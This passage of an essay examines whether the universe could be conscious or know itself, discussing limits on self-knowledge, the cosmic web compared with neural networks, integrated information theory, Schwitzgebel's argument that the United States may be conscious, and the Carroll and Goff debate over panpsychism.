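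Suppose a factory's inspection office can see what goes into the workshop and what comes out, but not what happens inside. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite series of tests on such a sealed box can establish everything it would do. A box that showed a green light the first thousand times someone pressed its button may show a red one the next time.

The office has a similar problem describing itself. To interpret its readings it needs physical standards, as a surveyor needs a metre stick. In the paper's model, except in trivial cases, the mechanism that applies a standard is more complex than the data it reads, so the office's readings do not contain enough bits to describe the mechanism. A second office that inspected the first would have both problems too.

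A system's model of itself or its surroundings therefore always leaves out something that could happen to it. Fields and his co-authors add that a system whose predictions became perfect would become entangled with its surroundings, and the two would no longer be separate systems. If they are right, a part of the universe that knew the rest perfectly would no longer be a separate part.

They also conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", meaning largely made up. They cite research by Nisbett and Wilson, whose subjects explained their own behaviour using common theories of why people do things instead of the actual causes. But the theorem does not justify so strong a conclusion, because an incomplete picture can still be correct. Anna can know that she has a toothache without knowing everything her brain would do in every situation. The paper itself accepts that systems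 can have useful models of themselves that they cannot fully test from inside.

### The quantum state of the universe

Relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in 1996, leads to another limit. A train passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, so her speed is defined only relative to something else. Rovelli thinks that all the changing properties of physical systems are relative in the same way. An electron, for example, has a definite spin only relative to something it has interacted with. Any physical system can be the observer, whether it is a person, a detector or another particle.

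Rovelli treats information as a correlation produced by an interaction between two different systems, which is the kind a measurement needs. He infers that no system can have information about itself, because "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself". The mathematics of information uses a broader sense of correlation, in which every variable is perfectly correlated with itself.

*Bohr meets Rovelli* (Dorato, 2020) concludes that nobody can know the quantum state of the universe. Nothing exists outside the universe to interact with it, and an observer inside it always leaves herself out of her description.

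This may not be a limit on knowledge, because the universe as a whole may have no quantum state to know. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* says that a quantum state always refers to two systems, and that a wave function of the universe plays no role in the theory. Adlam (2025), in *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?*, likewise argues that it would make no sense to assign this kind of state to the whole universe. A patchwork of local states would contain everything that anybody could observe. If so, the universe has no overall quantum state to know, just as it has no overall speed.

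In the many-worlds interpretation, the universe has a quantum state and each observer has access to only one branch of it, so the limit would be real ignorance. A physicist might still guess the state correctly from a simple theory of how the universe began, but no measurement made inside the universe could fully confirm the guess.

### Royce's map

Josiah Royce thought that an infinite whole could contain a perfect picture of itself. In an essay published with *The World and the Individual* (1899), he imagined levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing an exact map of England on it. Because the ground is part of England, the map must show the map, which must show a smaller map, and so on without end. The maps shrink towards a single point, the only one that lies exactly on the place it represents.

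Real soil and ink are made of atoms, so nobody could draw this map. But Royce argued that the idea contains no contradiction, because one simple plan determines the whole endless series. He believed that reality as a whole is a single mind that represents itself in this way.

Whole numbers show how this is possible. Match each number n with 2n:

1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6, 4 → 8, and so on.

Doubling matches each whole number with a different even number, so the even numbers can represent all the whole numbers despite being only a part of them. This representation also includes the even numbers themselves, which are represented by the multiples of 4, which are in turn represented by the multiples of 8. This would fail with only the numbers from 1 to 10, because just five of them are even.

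In an infinite universe, a part need not be too small to represent the whole, but Breuer's argument does not depend on counting. An endless row of numbered lamps, each on or off, can illustrate this, with the even-numbered lamps as the observer. If the lamps are independent, lamp 3 could be on or off without any change in the even-numbered lamps, so the observer could not tell which it was. Royce's scheme uses lamp 6 to represent lamp 3, but nothing yet ensures that it does so correctly.

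Now add a law that lamp 2n is always in the same state as lamp n. Lamp 6 then matches lamp 3, and lamp 12 matches lamp 6, so the even-numbered lamps give a correct picture of the entire row, including themselves. If two states permitted by the law differ outside the observer, they also differ inside it. The first step of Breuer's argument is therefore false, and his theorem does not apply.

However, the difference comes from the law, and a finite universe could have such a law too. If the tenth bit in the ten-bit universe always had to equal the ninth, only 512 states would be possible, and the observer could distinguish them all. With infinitely many lamps, every lamp can also have another lamp to represent it, whereas eight of the observer's nine bits could represent only themselves.

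The match would also have to be instantaneous. If each lamp passed its state to the lamp with twice its number, and this took a day, the even-numbered lamps would hold a perfect record of the whole row as it was yesterday. Breuer's theorem concerns present states, so it does not rule this out. But for a perfect record of the present, the part would have to match the whole without relying on signals, as Leibniz's monads match one another because God arranged it. No known law of physics guarantees such a match, and nobody knows whether the universe is infinite.

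The theorem of Fields, Glazebrook and Levin also would not apply to Royce's case, because it assumes a finite system. Wolpert's first result would still hold, since it makes no assumption about size. Even if the row of lamps could answer questions, it could not infer its own answer.

### What a universe could still know about itself

Breuer's theorem allows a great deal of self-knowledge. It shows only that there are at least two states of the universe that an observer inside it cannot tell apart. In principle, these could differ only in the position of one atom in a distant galaxy.

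The theorem also does not prevent a part of the universe from knowing all the laws that govern the whole. Svozil points out that any deterministic system able to run every possible program can contain a complete description of itself. This sounds like Royce's map, but it needs only a finite text, because the description can be a recipe. For example, consider this instruction:

Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

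Anyone who follows the instruction prints all of it, including the part in quotation marks. A program can produce its own text by the same method. However, someone who knows the rules may not know everything that will follow from them. Svozil notes that no general method can predict everything such a system will do, and that none can discover a system's rules by observing its behaviour.

Several observers can also know more together than any one of them could alone. Suppose that in the ten-bit universe, Anna's record is bits 1 to 9 and Ben's is bits 2 to 10. Each lacks one bit, but together they have distributed knowledge of the complete state. If different states can never merge, Anna and Ben cannot combine this knowledge in one record that is smaller than the universe. Ben could give Anna the tenth bit, but she would have to give up another bit to make room for it.

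Observers can also check one another, within limits. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, gives a separate proof that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, because it cannot establish whether its own observations are perfect. A second observer could establish this about the first, but would then face the same problem with its own observations. In some versions of relational quantum mechanics, asking whether two observers' results agree makes sense only from the point of view of a further system. Adlam's version avoids this by adding a rule that if Anna measures something and Ben then reads her undamaged record, he finds the result she got.

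Some cosmopsychists will reply that the universe does not need a record of itself. If the universe as a whole has experience, or if awareness can exist without a division between knower and known, no part has to represent everything else. Breuer's argument does not apply to this kind of awareness, because the whole is not a proper part of itself.

Whether such an awareness would be knowledge depends on what the universe could do with it. Suppose its experience included every star in the Andromeda galaxy. If it could use this experience to answer how many stars there are, something in the universe would have to hold the answer. If one part held it, that part would represent the rest, and Breuer's limit would apply to that part. If the answer were held in the state of the whole universe, Wolpert's first result would still apply. In either case the universe could not know everything about itself,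 though it might know a great deal.

If it could not answer any question, it would be like the baby in the pram. It might be acquainted with its own experience, but unlike an astronomer who had counted the stars, it would not know how many there are.

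## Whether the matter of the universe could carry a mind

An astronomer can count stars because her brain has parts that store information, connections between those parts, and signals that arrive in time to be useful. Some cosmopsychists hold that the universe has experience because of what matter is in itself, so their view doesn't require these features. But anyone who thinks the universe reasons or knows things must say what serves as its brain. The most popular candidate is the cosmic web, the network of galaxies, gas and dark matter that fills the universe, because pictures of it closely resemble pictures of nerve cells.

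### Brain tissue and the cosmic web

The astrophysicist Vazza and the neurosurgeon Feletti tried to measure this resemblance in *The Quantitative Comparison Between the Neuronal Network and the Cosmic Web* (2020). Their brain samples were very thin slices of human cortex and cerebellum, which surgeons had removed during tumour operations. They stained the slices to show the fibres inside nerve cells and photographed them through a microscope. For the cosmic web, they used 12 slices from a computer simulation of a cube of space about 330 million light years across.

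Vazza and Feletti first compared power spectra, which show how much of the variation in an image comes from large features and how much from small ones. A photograph of gravel, for example, has most of its power at small scales. The spectrum of the cerebellum between 0.01 and 1.6 millimetres was very similar to that of the simulated dark matter between about 3 and 330 million light years. As controls, they used images of clouds, tree branches and two kinds of turbulence. The spectra of these images were more regular and did not match, although they did not fully analyse the controls at every scale.

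The match is less impressive than it sounds. Vazza and Feletti lined up 1.6 millimetres in the brain with 330 million light years in space after a first look at the spectra, and nothing in nature determines which length should correspond to which. They also scaled the height of each curve to the total variation in its own image, so they compared only the shapes of the curves. They left larger scales, where the brain's curve was steeper, out of the close comparison. A power spectrum also ignores how features are arranged, so two images that look quite different can have the same spectrum. Vazza and Feletti themselves say that the samples show no "spectacular degree of similarity", especially at large scales.

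They then turned each image into a network, with the brightest spots as nodes. They linked two nodes if they were within 16 thousandths of a millimetre of each other in the brain, or about 4 million light years in space. The first of their two measures, the clustering coefficient, is the proportion of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. A node with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if two of them are linked, the coefficient is 2/6, or about 0.33. Typical values were between 0.1 and 0.4 in both the brain and the cosmic web. In networks of the same size with links placed at random, the value would be 0.002 or less.

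Random links are the wrong comparison, however, because linking nodes by distance produces clustering in almost any pattern. If two nodes are both close to a third, they are probably close to each other. Dots scattered at random on a sheet of paper and linked by distance have an average clustering coefficient of nearly 0.6, counting only dots with at least two neighbours.

The second measure, degree centrality, is the number of links a node has, divided by the number of other nodes. Nodes had about 4 links each on average in the cosmic web and about 5 in the cortex. The cosmic slices had roughly 4,000 nodes and the cortex slices about 1,900, so the average centrality works out to about 0.001 for the cosmic web and 0.0026 for the cortex. Vazza and Feletti report that their values are thousands of times higher than in random networks. That cannot be true of the averages, because a random network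 with as many nodes and links would have exactly the same average.

The most serious limitation is that nerve cells that are close together aren't necessarily connected. A cell may have no connection to its neighbour but send a long fibre to a distant part of the brain. Vazza and Feletti acknowledge that such long-range connections are crucial to the brain and that their method misses them.

Even a perfect match in structure would not show that the universe works like a brain. The slices had been soaked in formalin and set in wax, which preserved their structure but not their activity. The closest match was with the cerebellum, which seems to matter little for consciousness. It holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, but Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that people who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech without reporting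 any loss of consciousness.

Neyrinck, Elul and colleagues (2020) list further differences in *Exploring Connections Between Cosmos & Mind Through Six Interactive Art Installations*. A nerve cell has a membrane, a centre, and separate ends for input and output, while a cluster of galaxies has no clear boundary and no such ends. Brains have specialised regions, but one large region of the universe looks much like any other. Brains exist to communicate, but the cosmic web "is not a pathway of communication" because the distances are too great. Blood vessels, fungi and road traffic also form similar-looking webs.

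Vazza and Feletti also mention that the brain can store about 2.5 petabytes, and that describing the structure of the observable universe would take about 4.3 petabytes. They accept that the similarity may be a coincidence. The figures also measure different things, because the information needed to describe an object, which would fill many books even for a pebble, is not a memory that the object has.

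### How many signals the universe has had time to send

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder estimated how much thinking a universe-sized brain could have done. Hossenfelder (2022), in *Maybe the Universe Thinks. Hear Me Out*, supposes that clusters of galaxies are its nerve cells. Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal from our galaxy to a neighbouring group, M81, takes at least 11 million years. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and

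13.8 billion ÷ 11 million ≈ 1,250,

which she rounds down to about 1,000 exchanges since the Big Bang. A human nerve cell sends between 5 and 50 signals a second. At the slowest rate, 1,000 signals take 200 seconds, so the universe has had time for about as much activity as a brain gets through in three minutes. At the fastest rate, it would be only 20 seconds.

The estimate is rough because galaxies used to be closer together, which would have given early signals a shorter distance to travel, but the clusters also took billions of years to form. A person can have several thoughts in three minutes, so the figure does not rule out a thinking universe. But about a fifth of the brain's signals travel long distances, and Hossenfelder thinks these are also necessary for thought. The observable universe is about 90 billion light years across, so no signal has had time to cross it.

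As the universe expands, clusters that gravity does not hold together move apart at an increasing speed, so each exchange of signals between them takes longer than the last. If the expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, light that leaves today from a galaxy more than about 16 or 17 billion light years away will never reach us. Hossenfelder's estimate that a signal would need 90 billion years to cross the universe is therefore too optimistic.

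These exchanges also barely qualify as signals. Whether a nerve cell fires depends on what reaches it from other cells. Light from M81 reaches our galaxy all the time, but our stars would shine the same way without it. A physical system carries out a mental process only if its parts affect one another in the right way, and the universe might not meet that condition even if light could cross it faster.

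Hossenfelder considers a way round the speed limit. Space might contain enormous numbers of tiny shortcuts between distant places, too small even for a particle to pass through. She cites an estimate by the physicists Fotini Markopoulou and Lee Smolin that there could be as many as 10³⁶⁰ of them, compared with 10¹⁵ connections in a human brain. Since the shortcuts would not get longer as space expanded, signals could perhaps cross the universe quickly. She adds that there is "absolutely zero evidence" that these connections exist, or that they would let the universe think if they did. She concludes that a thinking universe is compatible with what physicists know. That is a very low standard, and connections alone would not make a mind.

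### Integrated information theory

A mind might not need anything like a brain. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, offers a test that in principle applies to any physical system, including the universe. Its supporters begin with the features they consider essential to every experience, then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists five such features: an experience exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured.

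The theory's measure of unity is φ, the Greek letter phi. Roughly, φ is how much difference it makes to a system if its parts stop affecting one another. Suppose that two units, A and B, can each be on or off. Every second, each copies the state that the other was in, but gets it right only 75% of the time. Both are on now. The chance that both will be on in a second's time is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If someone cut the connections and replaced each unit's input with the toss of a coin, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Then

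φ = 0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.66.

The full calculation also includes possible causes and compares different ways of dividing the system. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) shows that it gives the same number for this pair. Suppose instead that each unit copies its own last state with the same reliability. The chance that both will be on one second later is still 0.5625, but separating the units changes nothing, so φ is zero. According to the theory, the first pair may be very slightly conscious as a whole and the second is not, even though someone predicting the next step from the present state would see no difference.

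If A and B copied each other perfectly, their score would be zero under a 2026 revision of the theory, which added the requirement that a system's next state not be certain beforehand. McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, found that a perfect pair had some consciousness under the second, third and fourth versions. Supporters of the theory have therefore recently changed what it implies about one of the simplest possible systems. Under the new rule, a universe with perfectly deterministic laws would also score zero, at least if one described it in full detail, and so would a perfectly deterministic brain.

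The theory is about experience, not knowledge. Tononi and Koch hold that even a light detector connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience. It would distinguish "this" from "not this" but would not know that the difference had to do with light.

### Why the universe and the people in it could not both be conscious

Most things affect one another to some extent, so φ will be above zero for a great many overlapping systems, such as Anna's brain, half of her brain, and her brain together with Ben's while they talk. To avoid ascribing a mind to all of them, the theory has an exclusion rule: when systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with a small network of five groups. Each group has a φ of 0.19 and the whole network has a φ of 0.03, so there are five tiny minds and no larger one. In the same way, two people in conversation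 are two minds, because the links within each brain are much stronger than the links between them.

Anna's brain is part of the universe, so the two overlap. If she is conscious, then something in her head has a higher φ than the universe, and the universe is not conscious. Each of us knows from our own case that at least one part of the universe has experience, so if the theory is right, the whole does not. We can draw this conclusion without calculating the φ of the universe, and it would hold even if only a single mouse were conscious.

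Under this rule, the universe could have been conscious before anything in it was. It would then have stopped being conscious when some part first scored higher than the whole, which is almost the reverse of Nagel's picture of a universe gradually waking up.

The theory implies a kind of panpsychism. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that it divides all of space into non-overlapping patches, each with its own experience. Most of these experiences are so slight that supporters call them "ontological dust". Tononi and Koch's earlier account allowed that some matter, such as a grain of sand, might have no experience.

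Cosmopsychists can reject the exclusion rule, as Goff does when he adapts the theory. Tononi and Koch defend the rule mainly by arguing that experience is definite. When Anna looks at a red chair, she does not have a second experience of the same scene without the colour. But she would not notice if a larger mind had her experience along with many others. Barrett and colleagues, who defend much of the theory, accept that exclusion is the only basic feature of experience on its list that introspection does not make obvious, though they find it reasonable.

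Tononi and Koch also argue that without the rule we would count the same causes several times. This is not convincing, because we can credit both a whole and its part without counting twice. For example, when a striker scores, we credit both her and her team but count only one goal.

The rule also makes Anna's experience depend on things outside her. If engineers connected her brain to a huge machine and the combined system had a slightly higher φ than her brain, she would stop being a separate conscious subject, even if her brain worked almost exactly as before. Mørch argues that this conflicts with the theory's own claim that experience is intrinsic. Tononi and Koch accept such sudden changes. They predict that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres joining the two halves of a brain, one mind would at some point abruptly become two.

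### How well the theory stands up

The argument against a conscious universe is only as strong as the theory behind it. The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the brain's response. The response is complex and widespread in people who are awake, but simpler or confined to a small area in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Tononi and Koch regard this as a successful prediction, and doctors have used the method to assess patients with brain injuries. However, Barrett and colleagues point out that the results fit other theories equally well, and that the researchers measured only a rough stand-in for integrated information.

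Nobody has calculated φ for a real physical system. The formula needs the probability of each next state given only the present one, but as scientists usually describe the brain, its behaviour also depends on earlier states. The formula also needs separate units that change in separate steps, whereas physicists describe matter as continuous fields. Until someone solves these problems, the theory gives no definite score to a brain, let alone the universe.

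The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in 2014. Besides φ, the current theory uses Φ to measure the amount of consciousness a system has. A flat grid of simple switches, each connected to its nearest neighbours, can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough, even when every switch is off. It seems absurd that such a grid could be more conscious than a person. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience an empty space in which nothing ever changed, so a high Φ need not mean a rich experience. That makes the result less absurd, but it means Φ does not measure what most people would call the amount of consciousness.

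Grids may also be a problem for the argument about the universe. In physics, what happens at one point in a field directly affects only the points next to it, a little like the wiring of a grid. In the 2014 version of the theory, the same measure determined both which systems were conscious and how conscious they were. If a large enough region of space could score higher than a brain on that measure, people would not be conscious. The current version uses φ for the exclusion rule, and φ does not always grow with size. Tanabe proves that for a ring of units that each copy the one before, the best possible score approaches 1 as the ring gets longer.

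The unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, concerns whether the theory can be tested. In a network with feedback, signals can return to where they started. Any such network has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time, though it usually needs many more parts. Networks without feedback have a φ of zero, so the theory counts them as unconscious. In principle, one of them could behave just like Anna and give the same answers about her toothache. Because experiments on consciousness rely on what people report, Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind are either false or outside science, as Sanfey (2024) recounts in *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*.

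Tononi and Koch had already accepted that such systems are possible and called them "perfect" zombies. They would test the theory on healthy people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then extend it to other cases. This is sensible, but the universe is extremely unlike a healthy person.

The most ambitious test so far compared the theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast it widely, and that the front of the brain is central to this. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance what would count against each. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) studied 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Of these, 120 had brain scans,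 102 had magnetic recordings from outside the head, and 34 were patients with electrodes in their brains.

Integrated information theorists expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. Ferrante and colleagues found that a computer could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using data from electrodes there, compared with about 70% using data from electrodes at the front. Combining data from both areas did not improve on the results from the back alone. Twenty-five of the 657 electrodes at the back also showed activity that lasted as long as the picture did, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that areas at the back will stay synchronised for the whole of an experience, and the study found only brief synchrony. The rival theory did no better. Its supporters expected a burst of activity at the front when a picture appeared and another when it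 vanished, but in the main analysis none of the 655 electrodes there showed this pattern.

A 2026 review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test, in monkeys and mice, that supporters of both theories have since helped to plan. The 2025 study tested claims about where and when consciousness occurs in the brain. It did not measure φ or test the exclusion rule, so it hardly affects the argument about the universe.

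In 2023, a large group of researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Sanfey reports that they objected especially to its claim that an inactive grid could be conscious. The critics set out their case again in 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues replied. "Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters said in advance which results would count against it, and then found some of them. Strange consequences do not make a theory unscientific either. But the critics are right that its most distinctive claims remain untested, including those needed to settle whether a universe is conscious.

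### Whether a country could be conscious

Tononi and Koch use the exclusion rule to deny that the United States has a mind of its own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that most materialists have no such easy way out. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Materialists think that a rabbit is conscious because of how its matter is organised and what this enables it to do.
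2. They should also accept that aliens with very different bodies could be conscious, if they behaved intelligently enough.
3. Such an alien could have a body in several separate pieces, or a head full of insects in place of nerve cells.
4. The United States, considered as a single thing with people among its parts, processes a huge amount of information, keeps track of itself, and responds to threats and opportunities.
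5. So materialists should think that it is probably conscious too.

One of Schwitzgebel's imaginary species has limbs that can detach and roam while exchanging signals by light, so it thinks in several places at once. If these creatures wrote poetry and mourned their dead, it would seem prejudiced to deny that they felt anything just because their parts were separated. Americans are also physically separate and exchange signals, so separation alone would not rule out a conscious United States. Schwitzgebel does not insist that the United States is conscious, and a reader could treat the conclusion as a reason to doubt materialism.

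A materialist might reply that a country acts intelligently only because its officials are intelligent, whereas no nerve cell in a rabbit understands anything. This difference is real, but it is unclear why intelligent parts should prevent a whole from being conscious. The philosopher Ned Block imagined tiny aliens whose spaceships behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. If a person ate food made of these ships until they had replaced all the matter in her body, she would behave just as before, and it is hard to believe that her experience would disappear because the aliens had experiences too. The example counts against any rule that a conscious thing cannot have conscious parts.

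A better reply is that the argument depends on how similar a country and a rabbit are. Biologists don't know which features of a rabbit's brain are responsible for its experience. If experience requires something specific, such as a certain kind of rapid feedback between cells, a country could process a great deal of information and still have no experience.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right about the United States, his argument does not extend to the cosmos. The country counts its inhabitants every ten years and uses the count to divide seats in Congress, so it has information about itself that affects what it does. It also defends its borders and trades with its neighbours. The universe has no neighbours, and its clusters of galaxies have had time for only about a thousand exchanges, fewer than Americans make in a second. The universe does contain the United States, but a whole does not automatically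 have the abilities of its parts, as with the city and its flood gates.

A single galaxy might be better able to carry a mind in the future. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a civilisation that had spread throughout it could send 100,000 messages across it, one after another, in 10 billion years. If the messages helped the civilisation to act as a unit, Schwitzgebel's argument would give materialists some reason to think it had a very slow mind. Such a mind could perhaps grow to include the few dozen nearby galaxies that gravity holds together with ours, but most other galaxies would already be out of reach.

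## Whether a conscious universe would look any different

Suppose that panpsychists are right about electrons, or cosmopsychists about the universe. A physicist who wanted to check would look for something that happens differently as a result. The physicist Sean Carroll doubts that there is anything for her to find. Carroll (2021), in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, presents anyone who adds mental properties to physics with a dilemma:

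1. Either mental properties change how matter behaves or they do not.
2. If they do, the known laws of physics are wrong about the matter in human brains, where there is very good reason to trust them.
3. If they do not, they explain nothing that people do or say, including what people say about consciousness.
4. In either case, adding mental properties is an unpromising way to explain consciousness.

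By the known laws, Carroll means the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. It covers brains, though not dark matter or the Big Bang. Experiments have confirmed it for interactions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy, and the chemical reactions in a living body involve less than 10². Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of more than a billion for brains to fall outside it.

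Someone who thinks that minds change the behaviour of matter therefore has to say how. In quantum mechanics, the probability of a result a is |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is its amplitude. Carroll imagines replacing this rule with

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ),

where Mₐ is some mental feature of the situation. Ben's decision to raise his arm might then make certain reactions in his brain slightly more likely. Alternatively, the mass of an electron might depend on the mental state of the brain it was in, but then energy would not be conserved unless something made up the difference. Carroll does not say that such laws are impossible. He asks for the precision that physicists would demand of any other new law.

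Colliders test the Core Theory on a few particles at a time, while a brain contains about 10²⁷, and Carroll accepts that existing data may not rule out laws that apply only to very complex arrangements. But in the Core Theory, a field at one point responds only to the fields at that same point, so an electron cannot respond to how complex its surroundings are. A brain is also nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. If one divided it into cubes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres wide, a natural length scale for electrons, fewer than one in 100,000 would contain a particle.

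Some panpsychists might accept that brains break the known laws. Goff says in his published reply to Carroll that if brains have wholly new powers, the Core Theory will make some false predictions about where the particles in those brains will be. (A reader quotes this reply in the comments on Goff's *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021).) In principle, an experiment could find those errors.

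### Happy and sad electrons

Hossenfelder (2019) argues in *Electrons don't think* that experiments have already ruled out conscious particles. She assumes that a conscious particle must be able to change, because it is "hard to have an inner life with only one thought". If an electron could be in either of two inner states, which Carroll calls happy and sad, collisions that create electrons would produce both kinds, even if no instrument could tell them apart. Physicists would then count about twice as many electrons as the standard model predicts.

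Physicists have confirmed a hidden label in this way before. Quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, carry a three-valued label called colour. When electrons collide with their antiparticles at high energy, they produce about three times as many pairs of quarks as they would if quarks had no colour.

An extra label on electrons would also change chemistry. No two electrons in an atom can have exactly the same quantum properties. The lowest orbital has room for two electrons because their spins can differ, one up and one down. If each electron could also be happy or sad, whatever its spin, there would be four combinations:

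up and happy, up and sad, down and happy, down and sad.

With the extra label, four electrons could share the lowest orbital. A lithium atom has three electrons. Two fill the lowest orbital and the third is farther out, where other atoms can easily remove it, which is why lithium is a reactive metal. With the label, all three would fit in the lowest orbital. The nth shell of any atom would hold 4n² electrons instead of 2n². The first two shells would be full at a total of 4 and 20 electrons instead of 2 and 10, so we would expect beryllium and calcium to be inert, rather than helium and neon. The result would be the same even if happy electrons always stayed happy, because happy and unhappy electrons would be two different kinds of particle, and neither would keep the other out of an orbital.

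Hossenfelder considers a way round this. Electrons might be made of smaller parts, bound so tightly that no collider has yet separated them, and those parts might have different internal states. But if a collider does not have enough energy to reach these states, a brain certainly does not, so they could not contribute to human thought.

One reader of her post objected that if physicists smashed two mice together, nothing in the debris would show that mice can think. That is true, but a mouse thinks because of how its parts are arranged, which requires no new property in any of them, whereas an electron has no known parts to arrange.

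The experiments count only against an inner state that varies independently of everything else about the electron. As Carroll points out, if all electrons were happy, there would be only one variety to count. An electron's experience could also vary with its known physical properties. Nautilus' *Electrons May Very Well Be Conscious* replies to Hossenfelder that electrons already change, for example in position. If an electron had one experience with spin up and another with spin down, the lowest orbital would still hold two electrons.

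### Experience as what mass and charge are

Goff answered Hossenfelder in the comments under her post. He takes experience to be what spin is in itself, as he does with mass, and not an additional property of the electron. Hossenfelder replied that renaming spin "consciousness" leaves the standard model unchanged. Goff would agree, since he expects no change in any prediction. But his claim is about what spin is, and such a claim could be true even if it made no difference to any experiment.

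The same answer could also apply to the second half of Carroll's dilemma, because Anna's toothache would then cause whatever the matter in her brain causes, including her complaint about it.

Carroll disagrees, and compares two imaginary worlds. Matter obeys the Core Theory in both, but experience is fundamental to matter in only one. In that world, Anna says that her tooth hurts. Suppose the other world contains a physical duplicate of Anna who feels nothing, which philosophers call a zombie. The zombie says the same words and holds her jaw in the same way, because the same particles move according to the same equations. Carroll concludes in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that nobody's report of an inner experience is a reason to think that we live in the first world rather than the second.

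Goff replies that experience underlies behaviour as a laptop's hardware underlies Microsoft Word. Word could run on another machine, but the laptop's hardware still does something when Word runs on it. Carroll had already compared this idea to a coffee cup on an iron table. The iron holds the cup up, but it does not help explain why cups stay on tables, since wood would hold the cup up just as well.

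Each of them is right about something different. If experience is what mass and charge are, it does cause Anna's complaint, just as an iron table holds up the cup on it. But her complaint does not show whether experience is what mass and charge are, because someone who can see only the cup cannot tell whether the table is iron or wood.

Anna is not in that position, since the toothache is hers. Goff told Carroll in a podcast that he knows he is conscious because he is immediately aware of his pain, not because he observes his own behaviour. A zombie has no such awareness. He also suspects that thought is itself a kind of experience, in which case a zombie would not even think it was conscious. Joel Klassen questions this reply in a 2020 blog post. Saying "I am conscious" is something matter does. If scientists can fully explain what matter does without mentioning what it is in itself, it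 is unclear how the speaker's consciousness could have informed the statement.

Suppose Ben hears the doorbell and calls out that the postman has come. The postman did ring the bell, but Ben would have said the same if a neighbour had rung it. His remark is true and the postman caused it, yet it is no evidence that the visitor is the postman. Goff can say that Anna is like someone who also sees the postman through the window. Seeing him may justify her own belief, but it is strange that it makes no difference to what she would say.

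The reply from intrinsic nature therefore avoids any conflict with physics, but no measurement can support it. Daniel Dennett raised this with Goff after a talk in 2014, in an exchange Klassen quotes. Dennett said that any evidence for an intrinsic property would just be more evidence about what things do. Goff largely accepted this, saying it was a shame but was "the human epistemic situation".

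On Goff's account, a universe with experience looks the same as one without it. A universe that knew things would be easier to recognise, because it could use what it knew. This would break no law of physics, but it would require parts that store and use information. Astronomers could look for such parts in the universe at large, and the cosmic web does not seem to have them.

### Whether physicalists are in the same position

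Goff (2019), in *Reply to Jerry Coyne*, argues that his opponents' theories have no more experimental support than panpsychism. Scientists can ask people what they are experiencing while scanning their brains, and so learn which brain states go with which experiences. But materialists, dualists and panpsychists can all accept whatever the scientists find. Goff concludes that the choice between these theories has to rest on philosophical arguments.

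A standard rule of probability shows what this means. If A is panpsychism, B is physicalism and E is the result of some measurement, then

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E|A) / P(E|B).

The left side is the odds of panpsychism against physicalism after the measurement, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. If both theories make E equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how many such measurements are made.

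Goff is right that this applies equally to both sides. A physicalist who insists that electrons have no experience is also claiming more than any experiment could show. But a physicalist can decline to say what electrons are in themselves, and so make one claim fewer than a panpsychist, whose theory consists of such a claim.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar complaint about the critics of integrated information theory. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, he says that other theories of consciousness also lack meaningful tests, because nobody has perfect brain scans. Better scanners could reduce this practical problem by helping to settle which processes in a brain go with experience, but they could not help to settle whether the matter in the scanner has experience too.

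Panpsychists can point to one fact that we know without measuring instruments, which is that experience exists. If physicalism made this fact very unlikely and panpsychism did not, it would be strong evidence for panpsychism. However, physicalism makes it unlikely only if experience cannot arise from matter that lacks experience, which Strawson assumes and most physicalists deny.

Simplicity does not clearly settle the matter. Goff's view has one kind of intrinsic nature everywhere, while a physicalist adds nothing to physics but has to accept that some arrangements of matter have experiences. A solution to the combination or decombination problem may well add enough complexity to cancel any simplicity Goff's view had gained.

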